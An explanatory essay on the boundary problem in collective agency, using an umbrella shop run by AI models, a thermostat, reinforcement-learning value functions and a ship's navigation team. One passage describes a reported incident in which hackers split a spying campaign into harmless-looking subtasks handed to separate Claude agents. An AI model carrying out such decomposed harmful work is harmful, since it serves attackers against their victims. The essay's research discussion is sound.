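# The boundary problem: deciding which AI systems and humans form a goal-directed collective

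## Why a test for collective goals needs a boundary first

The boundary problem is deciding what belongs to a group before testing whether the group pursues a goal. Biologists face it with cells and colonies, and philosophers with companies and states. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because people run many AI models side by side, often with other people and ordinary software. Two observers who include different members in such a group can watch the same events and disagree about what goal the group pursues, or whether it pursues one at all.

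An invented example shows how this happens. A shop buys umbrellas at £6 and sells them at £10. Its shelves hold a hundred, and it sells forty a week. An AI ordering model counts the gaps on the shelves and proposes an order to fill them. An AI approval model cuts the order to fit the budget, if necessary, and places it. A manager sets the budget, normally £300 a week. When a leak ruins ten umbrellas, the ordering model proposes fifty instead of forty, the approval model approves the order, and the shelves are full again. Then the supplier doubles its price to £12. The ordering model still proposes forty, though the shop now loses £2 on each, and the approval model cuts the order to twenty-five, the most £300 can buy. The manager sees the loss and sets the budget to zero. Within a month the shelves are bare. When the price drops back to £6, the manager restores the budget and the shelves slowly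 fill.

The same events in the shop suggest different goals depending on whether the manager is counted as part of the collective. The two models alone appear to aim at full shelves, because they fill as much of the shelf as the budget allows, whatever the profit on an umbrella. The bare shelves do not refute this, since a system can aim at something and run into an obstacle, and for the models the budget is an obstacle like the leak. With the manager included, the three appear to aim at profit, because they let the shelves go bare for as long as each sale lost money and filled them again once sales became profitable.

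A *component* is anything that someone might include in a group or leave out, such as a model, a person, a tool, a server or a rule. A *boundary* divides the components into those inside the candidate group and those outside it, which make up the group's *environment*. A *collective* is a set of two or more components considered as one candidate agent. A system is *goal-directed* if it acts to bring about some outcome and, when circumstances change, adjusts its actions so that the outcome still comes about. An *agency test* is any procedure for judging whether, or how far, a system is goal-directed once its boundary has already been drawn.

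### What the test looks for

Much recent work on agency builds on *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). *Defining Agency* describes an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, and draws three conditions from this description. Individuality means that the system is distinct from its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of its interaction with those surroundings. Normativity means that the system regulates this activity by a norm, so it can succeed or fail.

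In their examples, a person with Parkinson's tremors is an individual and the source of the movements, but no norm governs the tremors, so they are not actions. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warming serves the kitten's needs, but the mother is the source of it. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) splits normativity in two, making four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own action, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions to them.

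The boundary does not sit beside the other conditions as an equal. Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality a precondition, because asymmetry and norms need a system to belong to. Their mathematics makes the point as well. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the conditions that govern how the two affect each other. Then

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

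Δp = H(S)

In the top two lines, each side acts on the other and neither has a special role. The asymmetry comes entirely from the bottom line, which holds only at certain times, and where p is the part of Q that the agent can alter by changing itself. For example, a diver at the edge of a cliff changes her whole relation to the ground by tensing her legs, while someone who slips off the same cliff falls under the same physical conditions without having altered anything. But S and E are in these equations from the start, and nobody can write the equations for the umbrella shop without first deciding whether the manager belongs to S or E.

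Whether the manager counts as part of the group changes the answer on every other condition. The budget cut is the group's own action if the manager is inside the boundary, and something that happens to the group if not. Including the manager also changes the norm from stock to profit. Adaptation changes too, because the group of three reacts to a lossmaking price and the two models alone do not. Abel and colleagues accordingly describe agency as the other three conditions, given a choice of boundary. They also hold that all four conditions depend on the observer's choices, which they call a reference frame.

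Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must draw its own boundary. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it keeps rebuilding the membrane that separates it from everything else. This criterion works well for cells but helps much less with the umbrella shop, where neither the pair of models nor the group of three rebuilds itself in a similar way. On a strict reading, neither would be an agent, and the disagreement about shelves and profit would be about nothing. That conclusion seems too quick, since an observer can use either description to correctly predict something about what will happen next.

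### Treating a system as if it had goals

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first uses its physics. The second uses its design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it shows. The third, which he calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this reliably predicts a wide range of the thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires. To exclude trivial cases, he gives the example of a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay exactly where it is. The description is accurate but useless, because we chose the desire to fit what we already knew the lectern would do.

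Dennett insists that although we are free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, whether it works is an objective matter. But the stance begins with "the object whose behavior is to be predicted", and somebody has to pick that object. In the umbrella shop, two different picks both give useful predictions. An observer who credits the models with wanting full shelves will predict their orders correctly, provided that someone passes on each week's budget. An observer who credits the group of three with wanting profit will predict the budget cut too, but will do badly in a week when the manager is ill and nobody changes the budget. Dennett allows that two patterns can both be real in the same behaviour, which fits this case, so we cannot always use predictive success to choose between boundaries.

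*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different objection. Predicting a system's behaviour does not explain what causes it, and the verdict may vary with how much agency the observer assumed. The shop example supports this. Within the group of three, only the manager responds to price, but she orders no umbrellas on her own. Calling profit her goal and the models merely her equipment therefore leads back to the group of three, because that group is the manager plus her equipment.

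### Three forms of the problem

The shop shows the mildest form of the problem, in which several boundaries are defensible, including more than the two discussed so far. The models run inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives them tools, memory and a way to pass messages. If the budget limit is a line of code in the scaffold, then the scaffold helps keep the shop solvent. The two models may be *instances*, or running copies, of one underlying model. The manager is the models' *principal*, the person on whose behalf they act, which is a reason to include her when asking who should pay for a bad order, but to exclude her when asking whether the software will behave if she is away.

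Boundaries can also be *gerrymandered*, or drawn so that their only merit is to yield the verdict somebody wanted. For example, a collective made up of only the ordering model and every customer who bought an umbrella on a wet day would seem devoted to keeping people dry. This is the same problem as the lectern, except that the membership is tailored after the fact instead of the desire. Asking for predictions about new cases will expose this kind of boundary. It will not expose an owner who, after a ruinous order, draws the boundary around the two models and says they were only filling shelves, because that boundary does have predictive merit, even though the owner has a motive for preferring it.

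Finally, collectives can nest inside one another. The shop aims at profit, but it may belong to a chain whose head office adjusts managers' budgets to protect the chain's cash, sometimes at the expense of the shop's profit. Both the shop and the chain can pass the test, which leaves open whether they are two agents or one agent described at two sizes.

An investigator can either name the members of a collective and then test it, or test many candidate groupings and use the scores to choose one. Someone who names the members first can choose them to get the result they want, though publishing the list before the test at least lets others see what was included. If the investigator searches through enough groupings instead, one will look purposeful by chance, and the test used to select it can't also count as evidence for it.

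One approach is to identify units by a rule that doesn't mention goals, as Biehl (2018) does in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. He argues that an entity must be identified before a sequence of actions and perceptions can be attributed to it over time, and that only such a sequence seems able to reveal a goal. His rule picks out patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also have this property, as he notes, but they are not agents, so a pattern can satisfy the rule without being an agent. When he wrote, there was no accepted formal method for identifying entities, even in the simple simulated worlds he studied.

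### Why AI researchers care

In AI safety, the question arose from a worry that AI systems could together form an agent with goals that none of them has, even if every system in use had a narrow task and no ambitious goals.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thought that people assumed far too readily that a group of AI systems would act as a single agent. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing bounded tasks, and argued that it need not act as one agent. A standard theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximised the expected value of some numerical score, its utility. But there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents, and rational agents left to interact can reach outcomes that could be improved for some of them without making the rest worse off. Some services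 will also compete, or will exist to criticise the others. Drexler's most basic objection was to drawing a boundary around the agents at all. Someone dealing with a set of agents can choose which of them to talk to, and a model that treats the set as one entity leaves out that choice.

These arguments succeed against the claim that a set of services *must* become a maximiser of a single utility function, but they are less effective against the weaker claim that the set might be goal-directed. The umbrella shop has no joint utility function, and its manager can talk to either model separately, yet the group of three still protects its profit when prices change. Drexler himself saw no clear line between agents and non-agents, and warned that coupled services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour.

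Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research argue more positively, in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), that agency can arise at the level of a whole system from much simpler agents, people and their surroundings. A system passes their test if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They define an agentic system as a collection of agents interacting with humans and the environment, and they put computers, "other humans" and other agents in the environment. The user who sets the task is harder to place. The definition has the agents interacting with the user, which suggests that the user is outside the system, but agency is supposed to emerge from that interaction, which suggests that the user is inside. In the umbrella shop, where the user is placed determines whether the system's goal is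 stock or profit.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that a group of AI agents might acquire harmful abilities or aims that belong to none of its members. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites this warning and describes incidents that partly bear it out. In one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used the company's model Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to other Claude agents. A check on any one of those agents would have found little wrong. To identify the harmful aim, the boundary has to include the hackers, who had the aim to begin with. The incident therefore shows a group doing what its members would probably have refused to do individually, but not a group of AI systems forming a goal of its own.

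Nobody can check that stronger claim until someone says what "together" includes. Imagine a social network whose moderation bots each filter unwanted posts or raise engagement, while users' political views drift steadily in one direction. Whether "the bots together" are steering opinion depends on whether the group contains only the bots, or also the staff who tune them and the users whose clicks feed back into them. The drift might turn out to be somebody's policy if the group includes the staff, but if it includes only the bots, the drift might be a by-product that no one would try to restart if it stopped. Anderson points out a related choice in how to describe a swarm whose agents misbehave. One can say that the agents made each other worse, or that the swarm is itself an agent and a worse one than its members.

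The field is still far from a settled rule for drawing these boundaries. *Open Questions In Collective Agency* (Hallgren, 2025) lists the boundary problem among the field's unsolved problems and compares four mathematical methods for locating agents. The first looks for statistical boundaries, where everything that passes between inside and outside goes through a layer of intermediate states. The second looks for the scale of description at which a system's present state best determines its next one. The third looks for information that exists only in the parts taken together, and the fourth weighs the burden of revising beliefs against the burden of coordination. Statistical boundaries appear at every scale, around the cell, the organ and the whole organism, and the method gives no reason to call any one of them the real agent. The other three methods need data, computing power or prior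 assumptions that are rarely available for large systems. Hallgren also lists as an open question whether the four methods would pick out the same agents in the same system.

He also describes a prediction market in which people and AI programs trade side by side. Engineers would normally define the traders first and then design the rules, while a biologist would watch the system to see where boundaries form. Neither approach works well here. Some of the programs may be communicating closely enough to count as one trader, and a person with an AI assistant may count as one trader or two. An AI program can also trade in thousands of markets at once, so a boundary around a single market would contain only part of it.

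## A thermostat and a learning program: several defensible boundaries around one device

A thermostat is much simpler than the umbrella shop, and nobody disagrees about how it works. A sensor measures the temperature of a room, and a controller switches an electric heater on if the reading is below the setting on a dial, or off if the room is warm enough. A resident sets the dial, normally to 20 degrees. People still disagree about whether the device is an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a thermostat adjusts its output to changes around it, but that most people would still refuse to call it a true agent. People disagree partly because "the thermostat" can refer to several systems.

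| Inside the boundary | Inputs | Outputs | Apparent goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | Sensor reading, dial setting | On or off signal | A reading that matches the dial |
| Controller and heater | Air temperature, dial setting, electricity | Heat | Air at the temperature on the dial |
| Sealed room with nobody in it | None | None | None that anyone could test |
| Ordinary room and its resident | Weather, price of electricity | Demand for electricity, heat lost through the walls | Comfort at an acceptable cost |

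Counting the heater as part of the system, along with the controller, changes what counts as a failure. If the heater burns out, the controller keeps sending its "on" signal while the room stays cold. An observer who counts only the controller would say the system is working but has run into an obstacle, while one who includes the heater would say the system has broken.

In a sealed room whose walls let no heat through and whose heater runs on a battery, the heater warms the air to 20 degrees, switches off and never comes on again. The air temperature, previously an input, is now inside the system, so the room has no outside temperature signal to respond to. An observer could still call 20 degrees the room's goal, but could only check by letting in cold air, which would give the room an input. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) requires by definition that an agent and its environment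 exchange signals, with at least two possible signals in each direction. An ordinary room leaks heat, so the weather remains an input. On a cold day it uses more electricity to stay at 20 degrees, much as a warm-blooded animal burns more food to stay warm.

Including the resident in the system changes the role of the dial, as including the manager changed the role of the umbrella shop's budget. Suppose the price of electricity rises and the resident turns the dial from 20 to 18. This is a disturbance to the controller, but if the boundary includes her, it is the system's action in response to the price.

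A movement inside the boundary is not necessarily an action, though. Suppose a timer replaces the resident and turns the dial down at eleven every night. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns that a fixed schedule can look like choice if an observer wrongly treats it as an action. Its test for control is whether different feasible actions would lead to different futures outside the system. A timer that can follow only one schedule has no alternative action, so it has no control in this sense, wherever the boundary is drawn.

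A boundary also doesn't show which side the agent is on. The controller takes in temperatures and gives out on and off signals, while the heated room does the reverse. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* notes that swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The controller differs from the room in how it responds to changes. If someone opens a window, the controller runs the heater for longer, but if someone jams the controller at "on", nothing in the room works to bring the temperature back to 20.

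### The four choices in a frame

Abel and colleagues use the thermostat to defend their claim that all four conditions for agency depend on a frame. For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of what acts and observes when the person uses it to feel their way across a dark room, much like a longer arm. If the person is whittling the stick instead, it is an object they are working on.

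Whether a system is the source of its own action depends on which causes the observer has written down. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. To make such judgements precise, Abel and colleagues draw on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. The paper's procedure takes a list of variables, intervenes on each in turn, and records which ones are adjusted to produce particular effects further down the causal chain. It labels those variables decisions and the effects utilities.

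Kenton and colleagues stress that these labels depend on what is on the list. If the list includes the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint counts as a decision and correctness as its goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the finished thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the goal.

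The definition also distinguishes the thermostat alone from the thermostat together with its design process, and counts only the second as an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the controller would still send "on" when the room was cold, which would make the room colder. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different controller. Kenton and colleagues treat most learning programs the same way. A trained program will usually not adapt if its actions start to have the opposite effect, but training under those conditions would have produced a different program. This distinction has become harder to make, because a language model with frozen weights can change its plan after reading that the heater now cools.

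Abel and colleagues argue that anything with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with all behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. To rule out such empty goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or useful explanations. Their example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which can be described as having that goal. Opening a window would help test this description. If the device works harder to hold 20 degrees, whatever the dial setting, it does aim at 20 and only its dial is broken. If it gives out the same heat as before and the room cools, the 20 degrees was a coincidence. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour underdetermines goals when nobody intervenes. An intervention like this one rules out some of the goals an observer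 could ascribe, but not all of them.

The last choice is what counts as adapting. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat adapts if any change of output counts, since it does different things in cold and warm rooms, but not if only a change of rule counts, since it always responds to the same reading in the same way. This dependence on a frame seems fairly mild, because "adaptive" is an incomplete description, like "nearby", and two people who say what they mean by it will have nothing left to dispute. They can agree, for example, that the thermostat adapts to an open window but not to a reversed heater.

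### One program with two optimal value functions

With a learning program, it is possible to calculate what moving the boundary does. In reinforcement learning, a program observes a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Its designers want it to collect as much reward as possible over time, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ. The *optimal value function*, Q*(s, a), is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

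Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over chance, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. While learning, the program has only an estimate f of Q*. The *Bellman error* of f is the gap between f(s, a) and the value of the right-hand side with f in place of Q*. If the Bellman error is zero everywhere, f equals Q*.

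All of this assumes that everyone agrees on what the state is, but *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that they may not, because the state depends on where they draw the boundary. Programs that learn video games commonly shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The states are small images if this step belongs to the environment and full screens if it belongs to the agent. Two full screens can shrink to the same small image even though one is worth much more than the other. Q* has a separate value for each full screen, but only a single value, somewhere in between, for the small image they share. The program runs the same code and makes the same moves in both cases. A thermostat whose sensor rounds to the nearest degree has the same ambiguity, since one can assign the rounding to the controller or to the room.

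Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one available action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program cannot tell A from B, so the only estimate available to it is 0.5 for both. If this limit on what the program can observe counts as part of the agent, the world has two states worth 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong for both. If the limit counts as part of the environment, the world has one state in which the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and 0.5 is the correct expected reward.

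The usual guarantee for such a program has this form:

average reward ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + δ))

where v* is the best achievable average reward, C reflects how well the training data cover the available actions, ε is the error due to limited data, and δ is the mean squared gap between Q* and the closest estimate the program can represent. In the example v* is 0.5, C is 1 and ε is 0. With the blur in the environment, δ is 0 and the guaranteed reward is 0.5. With the blur in the agent, δ is 0.25 and the guaranteed reward is −0.5, which is worthless because rewards never fall below zero. The program actually averages 0.5 either way, since it has only one thing to do.

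The Bellman error also depends on where the boundary is drawn. In a one-step game, it is the gap between the estimate and the expected reward. That gap is 0.5 in each of the two states and zero in the merged one. Jiang uses this to explain a result from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, that the Bellman error of a single estimate can't be determined from any amount of ordinary data. The data are the same under both boundaries, but the error is different.

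A badly placed boundary can also do practical harm. Imagine a game that ends with a guess at a hidden coin, where careful play beforehand makes heads more likely. A learner that cannot see the coin should play carefully and then guess heads. Suppose engineers train it to copy an expert that is optimal for a boundary that makes the coin visible. The expert wins however carelessly it played earlier, so the learner may learn nothing useful from copying it. Jiang proves a version of this, and notes that researchers risk a similar problem when they produce demonstrations by copying a simulator's entire memory, including the random number generator.

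His remedy is to look for conclusions that hold wherever the boundary is drawn, and he does this for an algorithm called *Fitted Q-Iteration*. The algorithm starts with any estimate f and a stock of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. For every recorded step it computes a target, r + γ max f(s′, a′). It then picks, from a fixed class of functions, the one with the smallest squared distance from the targets, and repeats the process with that function as the new f. After k rounds, the program takes whichever action the latest function scores highest. The algorithm uses states only through the numbers its functions assign to them. Those numbers don't change when someone relabels the shrinking of the image as part of the environment, so the algorithm doesn't depend on the boundary.

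The standard proof that the algorithm works does depend on it. The proof assumes that for every f in the class, the class also contains a function equal to the expected target in every single state, and the list of states changes with the boundary. Jiang asks for less. The class must contain a function g that matches the targets *on average*, over every spread of situations that the program's own possible policies could produce. A further condition ensures that minimising squared error will pick out g. From these assumptions he proves that some function f* in the class reproduces itself under the update, at least over those situations, and so can stand in for Q*. The guarantee is then

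average reward ≥ v(f*) − (2 / (1 − γ)) · (√(Cε) / (1 − γ) + γᵏV)

where "reward" means the total reward over time, v(f*) is what the program would earn by acting on f*, C and ε again measure the coverage of the data and the fitting error, and V is the largest possible total reward. More rounds shrink the last term. The guarantee is the same under every boundary. For the blurred program, the corresponding one-step result gives 0.5 whether the blur belongs to the agent or to the environment.

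The drawback is that Jiang can no longer assign a value to individual states, and he compares the program with f* instead of with the best conceivable player. He doesn't want researchers to throw out analyses that depend on a boundary, since the stronger assumptions in those analyses make the mathematics easier.

Under this remedy, an observer of the thermostat can still say that opening a window makes the heater run longer and that turning the dial to 18 makes the room cooler, because both are true whichever parts count as the system. The observer can no longer say that turning the dial was a disturbance or that the system aims at 20 degrees. The remedy works well for Jiang because he cares about the reward that a given program collects, which depends on the whole loop of program and game and does not change when the boundary moves within that loop. But a goal is supposed to belong to one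 side of the boundary, so someone who keeps only the conclusions that hold for every boundary may be unable to attribute goals at all.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticise a score that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based on Dennett's intentional stance. The score is how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with a level of competence chosen to fit. In an example from the 2024 paper, a mouse can go left or right and the cheese is on one side. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best such prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so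 the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the investigator measures. Almost any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, while a system that strongly pursues something the investigator didn't measure may score close to zero. They therefore recommend treating the score as evidence about a goal, and do not take a low score to show that there isn't one.

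Rajcic and Søgaard raise two further objections. The first is that if the grid contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random looks just like one that is searching as well as it can. The score for cheese is then zero, which seems reasonable if zero means "no evidence", so this objection only matters if we take zero to show that the mouse isn't seeking cheese. The second objection, about granularity, is more serious. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later, and all of these goals predict the same moves in the grid. Experiments can distinguish some such goals. For example, holding a candle near the thermostat's sensor switches the heater off in a cold room, which shows that the controller keeps the sensor reading steady, not the room temperature. But someone can always propose a finer goal that no experiment so far has ruled out.

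The next example has two mice in the grid, each choosing its move based on what the other will do. The diagram of causes now contains loops, and the computation needed to solve the problem grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. For any group of AI agents that respond to one another, measurement may therefore take too much computation to be practical, even if there is something objective to measure.

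Rajcic and Søgaard also failed to find goals by looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the weights do not directly encode goals, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. The result is a good reason to distrust a simple reading of raw weights, but the networks were very small and a better method might succeed.

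They argue on philosophical grounds that a score shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system, because Dennett's approach can justify several attributions of goals at once. They accept such scores as tools for suitable settings, provided that researchers state the assumptions. They propose putting agents into realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without first deciding what goals the agents have. However, researchers would still need to choose a boundary before looking for persistence.

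### Why a frame need not be arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour through a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and at 105 relative to the platform. Velocity is still objective, because everyone who measures the passenger's from the platform gets 105.

Verdicts about the thermostat can be objective in the same way. Once an observer has drawn the boundary around the controller and said which changes matter, an experiment settles whether the controller responds to them. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), the observer decides which conditions count as good for the system, and another observer might decide differently, but the dynamics of the system and its surroundings are physical and testable. How well a model fits a system is also a fact about the model and the system,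 so Rajcic and Søgaard can be right about what a score measures without the score being subjective.

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame "arbitrary", which could mean that the system does not dictate them or that they are all equally good. The first is true, as it is for the reference frame used to measure velocity, but it doesn't imply the second. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which one choice is plainly bad. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that advises it by predicting rewards. A modeller can accurately describe the pair as two agents or, in less detail, as one. But if the modeller treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as machinery, the standard analysis wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence the world or its own reward.

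The comparison with velocity makes the theory seem more developed than it is. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, in this case by adding the speed of the train, but nobody has a formula for converting a verdict about the controller into one about the room and its resident. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument but don't define a frame mathematically, and they leave open how to choose one.

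Another reply is that people who draw different boundaries are often talking about different things. "The controller responds to the air temperature" and "the sealed room responds to nothing" can both be true, just as a car can be heavy and its steering wheel light. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that the labels in their thermometer example differ because they apply to different objects. When the blueprint is on the list, the rule governing the thermometer describes how a workshop turns drawings into instruments, whereas without the blueprint it describes what sort of instrument gets made.

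Abel and colleagues grant that a new boundary may well pick out a new agent, but add that their case also rests on the other three conditions, which depend on choices too. That seems right, because two people can both mean the controller and still disagree about whether obeying a fixed rule counts as adapting. The reply that a new boundary picks out a new agent resolves only disagreements about the boundary.

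It also doesn't determine which of the systems deserves attention, and the tests are little help with that. For example, Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges a person and a robot assistant into one agent when they share a single goal. The researchers count this as a mistake because they had decided beforehand that the person and the robot were two agents.

Suppose the heater fails in January and the resident falls ill in a room at 9 degrees. The company that made the controller can show that the controller correctly sent the "on" signal all night, while the resident can show that the heating system she rented did not heat the room. Both are right, because the company is describing the controller and the resident is describing the whole heating system. A court that accepts both statements still has to decide who pays.

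## A ship's navigation team and a notebook: when tools count as parts

The resident in the cold room counted the heater as part of the heating system because the controller could not warm her without it. Sailors entering a harbour similarly depend on compasses and charts. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins treated the sailors and their instruments as a single system that works out where the ship is. He studied navigation at sea while working as a civilian scientist for the US Navy, and his main case is a helicopter transport ship he calls the *Palau*.

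### One position fix

In open water, one person usually navigates. Near a port, the work can be too much for one person, so a team of up to ten takes over and fixes the ship's position about every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe the steps in *Review Symposium*.

At a signal over the telephone circuit, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks the team has already chosen. Each looks through a sight with a scale linked to the ship's gyrocompass and reads off the landmark's *bearing*, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. They telephone the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, then lays the hoey on the chart so that the arm passes through the landmark, and draws a pencil line. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the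 depth of the water.

If a lighthouse has a bearing of 120 degrees, the ship must be on the line running from the lighthouse in the opposite direction. Two such lines give a position, and a third checks it. The three lines form a triangle, and Hutchins explains in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that a large triangle means something has gone wrong. The navigators then estimate where the ship will be at the next fix and choose three landmarks whose lines will cross there at steep angles.

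### Why Hutchins counted the charts and instruments

The bridge team works out the ship's position together. A bearing taker may treat a bearing as just three digits to read out, while the plotter works from numbers that other people have measured. Hutchins argues that a group can have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually. He uses "cognitive" broadly, for any process that carries information from one medium to another and transforms it, inside or outside a head. A bearing starts as the angle of a sight and becomes a spoken number, a written number, a setting on the hoey (a one-armed protractor) and finally a pencil line. The position first appears where the lines cross on the chart, so a study of what each sailor knows would miss that step.

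It would also misjudge the skills involved. In a passage quoted in the same symposium, Hutchins says that each tool replaces the task with a different one rather than amplifying anyone's abilities. The hoey, for example, replaces a calculation with lining up a straight edge, so a test of the plotter's trigonometry would be a poor measure of how well the team finds its position.

The reliability of the fixes also depends on the team. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched teams on several ships and found that individuals made surprisingly many errors, but that the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. The triangle exposes some errors. Sailors catch others because they start with the simplest jobs and work their way up, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Some ships also appoint an evaluator, who only monitors how the others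 do the calculations. Someone who studied the sailors one at a time would expect much worse fixes than the team produces.

The team also adapts when circumstances change. On one ship, the gyrocompass failed as the crew entered a narrow channel. The bearing takers could then measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, known as the relative bearing, and the crew had to calculate the rest:

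true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

A landmark's true bearing is the sum of the ship's magnetic compass heading, deviation (a correction for the ship's own magnetism), variation (the angle between magnetic and true north), and the landmark's bearing relative to the ship. If these are 50, 3, 14 and 53 degrees, the true bearing is 120 degrees. The crew forgot deviation, which in this example would give 117 degrees, and worked through 38 lines of position before they noticed.

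Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that after a chaotic search the team settled into a stable new way of working. Some of it was deliberate, but nobody planned the new division of labour, which arose as each sailor adjusted to what looked like a local problem. Hutchins concludes that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did. The team fits the definition of a goal-directed system well, since it lost an important instrument, changed what it did and went back to producing good fixes. An observer who treated every sailor as a separate agent could easily miss this larger adjustment and see only people coping with their own tasks.

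The hoey helped the crew find the missing term. The plotter nudged its arm slightly clockwise on one line after another and saw that this would shrink the triangle, which was too large. Turning the arm clockwise increases the bearing, so all three bearings needed a small addition, which suggested that something was missing from the sum. Hutchins acknowledges that nobody could observe that last step. He also says that his 1995 book failed to explain the discovery because it left out how the navigators used their bodies. Explaining what the system does therefore requires describing how someone handles the hoey, as well as counting it as part of the system.

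In a book review, Button (1997) objects that removing all the cognitive vocabulary from Hutchins's account would lose nothing about how the team navigates. That is a good reason not to call the bridge a mind, but it doesn't affect the choice of unit, because the team corrects its members' errors and recovers from a broken compass whether or not anyone calls this cognition.

The sociologist Bruno Latour, another contributor to the symposium, complains that Hutchins drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Engineers and cartographers placed the landmarks at the mouth of San Diego harbour to match the charts, so Latour sees no reason to count the chart as part of the system but not the landmarks. Hutchins defined his system by a job, navigation as done by the team on the bridge, and it is rarely clear where a job ends. Widening the job can also change the goal. The team alone aims to know where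 the ship is, but if we include the officer who directs the ship and the sailor who steers it, the aim is to get the ship into port.

### Otto's notebook

Hutchins's system spans a whole team, whereas Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, ask how far one person's mind extends. Their answer rests on the parity principle: if something outside the head does a job that we would readily count as thinking if it were done inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

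Players of the video game Tetris fit falling blocks into gaps. Imagining a block turned by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, whereas choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether the block will fit, not only to position it. If a brain implant turned the image just as quickly, we would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

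Clark and Chalmers then apply the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and they hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. If Otto had a twin who was identical from the skin inwards but whose notebook listed 51st Street, the twin would have a different belief and walk to a different place.

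Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. The notebook would then have to appear in the explanation of almost everything he does, which they consider as needlessly complicated as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also reject the objection that Otto could lose the notebook, because Inga could lose her memory to drink or a surgeon's mistake.

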